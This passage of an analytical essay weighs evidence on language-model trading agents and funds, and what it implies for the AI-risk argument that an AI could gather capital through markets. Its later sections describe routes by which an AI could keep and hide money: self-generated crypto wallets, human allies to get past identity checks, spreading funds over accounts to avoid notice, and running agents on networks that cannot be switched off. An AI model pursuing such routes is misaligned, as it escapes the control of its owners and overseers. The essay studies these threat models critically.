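No organiser appears to have published results from a real-money contest with the models of late 2026. Alpha Arena's Season 2, which might have supplied some, had not started by November 27. The nearest evidence is from tests without real money, which show little improvement. Claude Fable 5's choices in recorded market situations were close to chance, and GPT-6 Astra, the best model in *Quant-Arena*, did not beat an equal-weighted portfolio of Chinese shares.

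Newer systems have improved much more at forecasting events, and have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. The models' age therefore explains the losses on Kalshi more convincingly than those in crypto. The outcome of an election or a court case depends on facts that a model can look up and reason about, whereas the price of Bitcoin an hour from now depends far more on orders that other traders have not yet placed.

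### How professionals use the models

Large financial firms already use language models for much of their work outside trading. Bloomberg reports that quantitative funds use them to parse news, hedge funds to draft memos and banks to detect fraud, and that firms such as JPMorgan Chase and Balyasny Asset Management have adopted them widely. The firms keep a "human in the loop" when trading real money. Sina describes a similar division at Chinese brokers and asset managers, where models extract information, monitor sentiment and write reports, while quantitative systems and people decide on trades and control risk.

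This caution is only weak evidence that models can't trade. A bank that answers to clients and regulators would want a person in charge even if the model traded slightly better. Sury argues in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the funds using AI well are not the ones that get the most attention. If he is right, published fund results give a poor picture of the best professional use of AI.

AI has a larger role in a few funds. Clinton's firm launched an exchange-traded fund, the Intelligent Livermore ETF, in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that people would give a "committee" of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini financial data and the public statements of investors such as Warren Buffett. The models would pick the shares, and people would execute the trades to guard against hallucinations and errors.

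Returns are also available for two hedge funds. Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* covers AIA Macro, a fund of over $4.5 billion that uses AI to make investment decisions. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report, describes AI Clarity, which the start-up Poesis plans to open to outside investors in early 2027.

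| Fund | Period | Return | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Livermore ETF | September 17, 2024 to June 30, 2025 | +7.5% | Global share index +11.9%, S&P 500 +11.3% |
| AIA Macro | January 1 to September 29, 2026 | +16.4% | S&P 500 +11.5%, Bridgewater's main fund +18.4% |
| AI Clarity | October 2026 | −0.3% | S&P 500 almost −1% |

The Intelligent Livermore ETF is the most relevant of these because language models picked its shares. It trailed the global index by 4.4 percentage points, and its fees account for only about 0.6 points of that gap. The fund's annual report credits the models with choosing Latin American and Japanese shares and gold, and says that biotech and medical device companies held back its performance.

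The gap is too small to show that the models chose badly. If a fund like this typically differs from its index by 8% in a year, the difference over the nine and a half months would typically be about 7%. Digrin's *Intelligent Livermore ETF (LIVR)* shows that the fund's price rose by almost another 15% between June and October 2025, which may have narrowed the gap. MarketBeat's *Intelligent Livermore ETF (LIVR) Price, Holdings, & News* now lists the fund as potentially delisted, so it may have closed.

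Bridgewater's result is better, but it may have little to do with language models. The firm began this AI strategy in 2018 and has a team of 80 working on it. Reuters does not report that the fund relies on language models. A macro fund trades on economic trends across many markets, so a share index is a poor comparison. The AI fund earned slightly less than Bridgewater's main fund over nearly the same period.

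AI Clarity most resembles the agents in the contests. Its agents choose 80 to 100 large US companies and decide when to buy and sell, while people set limits and approve the trades. The agents also bet against the share index when they see signs of a downturn, which can reduce losses in a bad month even if they have no skill at picking shares. A lead of less than a percentage point over one month is no evidence of an edge. Poesis also let agents run two strategies without human help for a week. The agents stayed within their mandates, which is encouraging for control but does not show that they can make money.

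Lumenai Investments' *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026) announced another fund for June 2026, with agents making the decisions, but gave no results. The record of funds that used older kinds of AI is not encouraging. CFA Institute's *The US Investment Olympics* (2022) calculated that AI-run exchange-traded funds had an alpha of −0.9% a year from 2017.

### Predicting earnings and profiting from them

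Language models look better at the narrower task of predicting the direction of earnings estimates. Intelligent Alpha's benchmark gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of investor calls and economic data, and allows up to ten web searches. ChatGPT achieved the best result so far in the fourth quarter of 2025, when it was right 68% of the time. Intelligent Alpha sells a fund driven by language models, so it benefits from good scores.

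Whether ChatGPT's 68% is impressive depends on what a simple guess would have scored. *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026) reports that 85% of the S&P 500 companies that had published results by early August 2026 had beaten analysts' forecasts, one of the highest rates on record. If Intelligent Alpha scores whether companies beat forecasts, always predicting a beat would probably have done better than ChatGPT. If it scores whether analysts will raise or lower their estimates, a simple guess could be much less accurate, and 68% could be a good result.

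The score is also the highest of ten models' scores. If all ten had a true accuracy of 60% and each made 100 independent predictions, the best would be expected to score between 67% and 68% by chance. Older methods have also reached this level. Chhaochharia, Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the biases of individual analysts, and it predicted whether earnings would be above or below the forecast 68% of the time. The companies and periods differ, so the two scores are only loosely comparable.

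Even an accurate earnings forecast may not make money, because the share price already reflects what investors expect. Suppose a share rises 2% if the company beats the forecast and falls 8% if it misses. Someone who buys before the announcement breaks even only if the company beats the forecast often enough:

break-even rate = fall ÷ (rise + fall) = 8 ÷ (2 + 8) = 80%

A buyer who is right 68% of the time would lose 1.2% per trade on average, before costs.

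Earnings are also a small part of what moves the price. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* reports that the earnings surprise, the gap between reported and forecast earnings, explains only about 5% of share price movements on the day. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If surprises and price movements are roughly normally distributed around zero, someone who knew every surprise in advance would predict the direction of the price correctly this often:

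½ + arcsin(0.22) ÷ π ≈ 57%

A forecaster who predicts 68% of the surprises correctly would get the direction of the price right only about 53% of the time. If the typical share moves 5% on the day, the expected profit is about 0.26% per trade before costs.

That would be enough for a fund that made thousands of such trades, but the estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the market reacts as strongly to a surprise that a model could foresee as to one that nobody foresaw. Dhillon describes a commercial forecast that gives more weight to recent estimates from analysts with a good record. Other analysts often revise their estimates towards this forecast in the weeks before the announcement, which can move the share price early. If a model reaches the same conclusion only the day before the announcement, much of the profit may already be gone.

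Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy of Chicago Booth tested how well three leading models could explain price movements on the day of an earnings announcement. They used nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025 and ran the test live to rule out lookahead bias. The best models explained about 17% of the movements, more than three times as much as the earnings surprise did. These models used details from managers' comments and guidance, and accounted for good news often being in the price already. But they relied on what companies said on their earnings calls, and a trader can profit from that only by acting before the price has finished adjusting.

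## What the results imply for AI gathering capital through markets

Writers on AI risk have long treated trading as one way for a very capable AI system to turn intelligence into money, and money into influence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that would help such a system take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes as making money to spend on the takeover. Bostrom calls one of these abilities a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Also in 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined AI "outsmarting financial markets" in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

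In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as highly paid people, including quantitative traders. He argues that the developer could still run several hundred million copies for a year on the computing power it used to train the first one, and that the copies could make money in markets and spend it on property and more computing power. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that money helps with many objectives, so a system that plans well may seek it even if nobody intended that.

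To gather capital by trading, an AI needs a lasting edge, enough starting money, room to grow, and control of the proceeds. An AI that lacks one of these could still earn money by selling its work or steal it by hacking. The contests mainly tested for an edge. They provide little evidence about growth, because the accounts were so small, and none about whether a model could keep its profits, because those belonged to the organisers.

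### An edge over rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that almost nobody can beat a heavily traded market. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they explain that when a fund learns something new about a company, it buys shares and raises the price until the knowledge has no value left. One piece of knowledge therefore yields a limited amount of money.

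The results do not rule out an AI system that could beat the market. A price is efficient relative to a particular trader if that trader cannot predict how it is wrong. Magnus Carlsen's chess moves are efficient relative to an amateur, who should assume that a strange move has a purpose, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. Similarly, a share price that no person can improve on may contain errors that a much more capable system could detect.

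Katja Grace doubts that AI trading would be as profitable as it seems. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she points out that AI systems can beat people in a zero-sum contest without gaining more from it than people did. Some systems, like the weather, are also too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Markets may be partly like this, since the direction of share prices would be hard to predict even with advance knowledge of every earnings surprise.

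Grace also argues that autonomous trading agents should be compared with people who have their own AI tools. A hedge fund can use the same model that an agent runs on and add private data and faster execution. Anyone could pay to use most of the models in the contests, so any edge the models got from reading public news was also available to their rivals.

If one developer had a system far ahead of everyone else's and kept it private, however, no rival could make the same trades first, and the edge could last as long as the lead did. The contests can't test that case and are more relevant to Karnofsky's scenario, in which the systems are roughly as good as human professionals and many organisations are likely to have them.

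### From $10,000 to $1 billion

At a constant annual growth rate r, the time an account needs to reach a target is:

years = ln(target ÷ starting money) ÷ ln(1 + r)

The table shows how long it takes to reach $1 billion if the trader reinvests all profits and pays no tax.

| Growth per year | Starting with $10,000 | Starting with $1 million | Starting with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 years | 38 years | 13 years |
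| 66% | 23 years | 14 years | 4.5 years |
| 100% | 17 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

Starting money matters most when growth is slow. It also matters because running the model costs money. Each model in Alpha Arena's first season made roughly 10,000 decisions in 17 days. At one cent per call, that would cost $100, or 1% of its $10,000 account. Over a year, the calls would cost about 21% of the starting balance, which would consume the entire profit of a model earning 20%. On a $1 million account, the same calls would cost about 0.2% a year.

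A trader with a reliable edge could grow faster by using leverage. If returns are roughly normal and the trader keeps leverage at the best level, the fastest possible growth depends only on the annual Sharpe ratio, S:

growth per year ≈ e^(S²÷2) − 1

This is about 65% a year for a ratio of 1 and about 640% for a ratio of 2, before adding the risk-free rate. At the higher rate, an excellent trader would turn $10,000 into $1 billion in less than six years if markets could absorb the trades.

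But an account with this much leverage has a 50% chance of losing half its value at some point, even if the edge is real. With twice the best leverage, long-run growth drops to zero. An agent that overestimated its edge by a factor of two would use that much leverage, and it would need months or years of trading records to detect the error.

Small sums have occasionally grown much faster, as Theo Summer's $35 did on Kalshi. But even if his gain came from skill, he could not repeat that growth starting from the larger sum.

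### How large orders move prices

In stock markets, researchers have found that a large order typically moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size:

price impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimated c for Apple shares at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, using about half a billion events over 178 trading days. The data did not identify which trades belonged to the same large order, so the researchers had to reconstruct the orders. The square-root rule fitted the results much better than the rule many economic models predict, in which impact rises in proportion to size.

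Institutional investors usually split a large order into many small ones, but this does not remove the price impact, because the rule applies to the series as a whole. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier estimates from several markets, most of them close to a square root. Concealing the trader's identity may not help much either. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that when Tokyo trades were randomly reassigned to different traders, the resulting artificial orders had the same impact as real ones. This suggests that prices respond mechanically to trading, whoever is behind it.

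Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2% and $1 billion of trading a day, and a trader correctly expects it to rise by 0.2% on average. With c at 0.69, the trader's profit before fees and the cost of selling later depends on the size of the order. The order raises the average price paid by two-thirds of its final impact, because the first shares cost less than the last.

| Order | Share of daily trading | Final price impact | Average extra cost | Expected profit |
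|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.003% | $20 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.03% | $1,700 |
| $21 million | 2.1% | 0.20% | 0.13% | $14,000 |
| $50 million | 5% | 0.31% | 0.21% | −$2,900 |
| $100 million | 10% | 0.44% | 0.29% | −$91,000 |

An account the size of those in the contests barely moves the price. The most profitable order is $21 million, and a larger one earns less even if the forecast is just as accurate. With the bias-corrected estimate of c, the most profitable order would be about four times as large, but orders above that size would still earn less.

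The profit from the best order increases with the cube of the edge. If the trader could foresee a 0.4% rise instead of 0.2%, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large, about $112,000. This supports the case for a large capability lead, since a system that found much larger pricing errors could also profitably place much larger orders.

Competition reduces profit. If ten traders have the same 0.2% forecast and each chooses the best order for itself, they buy about twice as much in total as a single trader would. Each then makes about $400, and their combined profit is about $4,100, compared with $14,000 for the single trader. Many copies of one model could keep the full $14,000 if they coordinated perfectly, but they would have to find other mispricings to earn more.

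### Why Medallion stayed small

Medallion, a fund run by the US firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known example of a fund that had a very large edge but stopped compounding its profits. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Its managers limited it to about $10 billion in later years and regularly paid out the profits, mostly to the firm's own employees.

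Medallion made its money from many small, short-lived price movements. A larger fund would have had to place larger orders, which would have used up more of each movement. Reinvested profits would therefore have earned much less than 66%. At 66% a year, a $10 billion fund would exceed $100 trillion in about 18 years, which no set of short-term price patterns could support. Renaissance's larger funds for outside investors hold shares for longer and have had far lower returns.

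An AI system that found an edge like Medallion's would probably reach a similar point. It would grow exponentially while its wealth was small, then by a roughly fixed amount each year. If it could make the $14,000 from the example in each of 1,000 different shares every trading day, it would earn about $3.5 billion a year, and more capital would not increase that. A few billion dollars could buy a lot of computing power but would be far too little to outspend governments.

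How much money an AI system could make in markets depends on how many opportunities it can find. Renaissance had a few hundred employees, whereas Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AI workers that could search more markets and might also invest in companies or start them. In that case, much of the money would come from ordinary business rather than trading.

### Who controls the money

In both main real-money contests, the organisers owned the accounts and could stop the trading. Zhang and colleagues describe further controls in Prediction Arena, where the software let agents use only approved tools for trading, searching the web and keeping notes. The agents could not run programs on the organisers' computers or contact the exchange directly. After each cycle, the software checked the account against the exchange's records, and people monitored the contest. Under these conditions,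 a model could not have spent its profits, however large, on anything except further trades.

Outside a contest, the owner of an AI system would normally own its profits too. Grace argues that if earnings go to the owners, there is less reason to expect the systems to build up power of their own. A trading AI could still increase the influence of the company that owns it, even if it keeps none of the profits. Renaissance's profits, for example, made Robert Mercer and Jim Simons rich enough to become major political donors.

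An AI system would have difficulty opening a separate account in the traditional financial system because it has no legal identity. US banks and other financial institutions must identify their customers under Know Your Customer rules, and they can block payments or freeze accounts. Kalshi, as a regulated US exchange, also verifies its customers' identities. An AI system would therefore need a false identity or a person or company to open the account for it.

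Cryptocurrency removes this first barrier. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that a new address requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate. Whoever has the private key can move the funds without a bank's permission. A model that only writes orders for a harness, as in Alpha Arena, does not have this control, but software toolkits now let agents create and manage their own wallets. Some developers also run agents on decentralised networks, where no single company may be able to switch them off.

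The companies behind the main dollar-linked cryptocurrencies, such as USDC, can freeze tokens at a particular address, so Marino and Juels go too far when they write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. Authorities can also pressure the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, though they note that users can get around this through poorly regulated exchanges and services that hide the origin of funds.

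The paper's best-known example of an AI agent with money involves promotion instead of trading. The agent, Terminal of Truths, received a wallet containing a token called GOAT and began to promote it. Its holding rose to more than $1 million. This shows that an AI system can become wealthy on paper without any skill at predicting prices. The agent might not have been able to sell the tokens for that amount, since a large sale would have pushed the price down.

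An AI system might also persuade people to act for it. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could tell human allies how to make money and have them rent servers and buy property in their own names. Authorities would then see only human owners. This makes legal ownership a weaker safeguard than it appears, but the AI would also have to rely on people who could refuse, keep the money or report the plan.

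Very large gains would provoke a reaction as well. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that collected trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance. Closing them seems unlikely, but exchanges could limit the size of positions or demand more collateral long before an AI's gains reached trillions. A system that spread a few billion dollars over many accounts would be harder to notice.

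### What the losses imply about later models

The losses show that the models of 2025 and early 2026 could not reliably make money with the software and data they had. Later models could do better. AI systems nearly closed a wide gap with professional forecasters in about a year, so their earlier results would have been a poor guide to their later ones. Trading ability may or may not improve in the same way, and tests of newer models have so far found little sign of an edge.

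A short contest should also change a reader's opinion very little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a 90% chance that it has no edge. In a 17-day contest, a model with that skill would pass the usual significance test 11% of the time, and one without it would pass 5% of the time. If the model fails the test, the chance that it is skilled becomes:

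(0.10 × 0.89) ÷ (0.10 × 0.89 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.4%

Results from thousands of agents trading over longer periods are stronger evidence, and the trading services that have published such results also report losses. But those agents mostly used a few cheap models. Their results make an edge unlikely for similar agents, and are much weaker evidence about a more capable system with better data.

The argument from AI risk usually concerns a future system far more capable than today's, so almost no result from a current contest could count against it. Its supporters therefore can't treat a winning account as confirmation while dismissing the losing ones. Grok 4.20's gains and the other accounts' losses come from equally short records.

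### Success that nobody reports

Business Standard also reported Alexander Izydorczyk's expectation that people with a working strategy will keep quiet about it, and the market-impact example supports him. A trader who shared the 0.2% forecast with nine others would earn about $400 instead of $14,000.

The same reasoning raises the question of why a company would sell access to a profitable trading model instead of just trading with it. SUI Group says the models on Nof1's planned consumer platform aim to "eclipse human and algorithmic traders". If the models had a large edge, Nof1 and its investors could earn more by trading with them privately, unless the models could profitably trade much more capital than Nof1 and its investors had. Selling the models to many customers would also tend to destroy the edge.

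Silence is weak evidence against a hidden success, even though successful traders have an incentive to keep quiet. Suppose someone puts the chance of a hidden success at 20% and thinks a successful trader would stay silent 90% of the time. If nobody has succeeded, silence is certain. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate from 20% to about 18%. The drop is small because a successful trader would probably stay silent too.

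Large successes are also hard to hide completely. Renaissance kept its methods secret, yet outsiders learned that its Medallion fund was extraordinarily profitable. A fund with a new edge might close to outside investors, as Medallion did, or hire heavily and pay its staff unusually well. Its rivals might find that their strategies no longer worked. On a public blockchain, anyone can see that an account keeps making money, even if they don't know who owns it or whether an AI system is trading.

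### Evidence that would support or weaken the argument

The most direct evidence that an AI could gather capital by trading would be a model that kept an edge for long enough to rule out luck. An organiser could then run the model with $10,000, $1 million and $100 million to test whether its strategy works with larger sums. Profit per dollar should fall as the account grows, and how quickly it falls would show roughly how much money the strategy could use.

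Comparing trading profits before and after a model's public release would test the competition argument. If a developer traded privately with a new model and its profits disappeared within weeks of release, competition from rivals using the same model would be a likely cause, though the organiser would have to allow for changes in the market. Profits that continued for a year after release would suggest an advantage that competitors could not easily copy.

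A profitable account does not show that a model can keep money from its owner, so evidence about control would have to come from elsewhere. The research organisation METR already tests whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet, according to Marino and Juels. A harder test, which would need strict containment, would check whether an agent could pay for its own computing from its profits for months and move the money without a person's help.

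The argument that AI could gather capital through markets would be weaker if new models kept failing despite clearly better forecasting, good data, low costs and enough time to show an edge. It would also be weaker if each new generation made a profit only until rival traders adopted it. Neither result would rule out success by a system far better than anything its rivals could use, but both would suggest that steady improvement alone is not enough for trading agents to gather capital.
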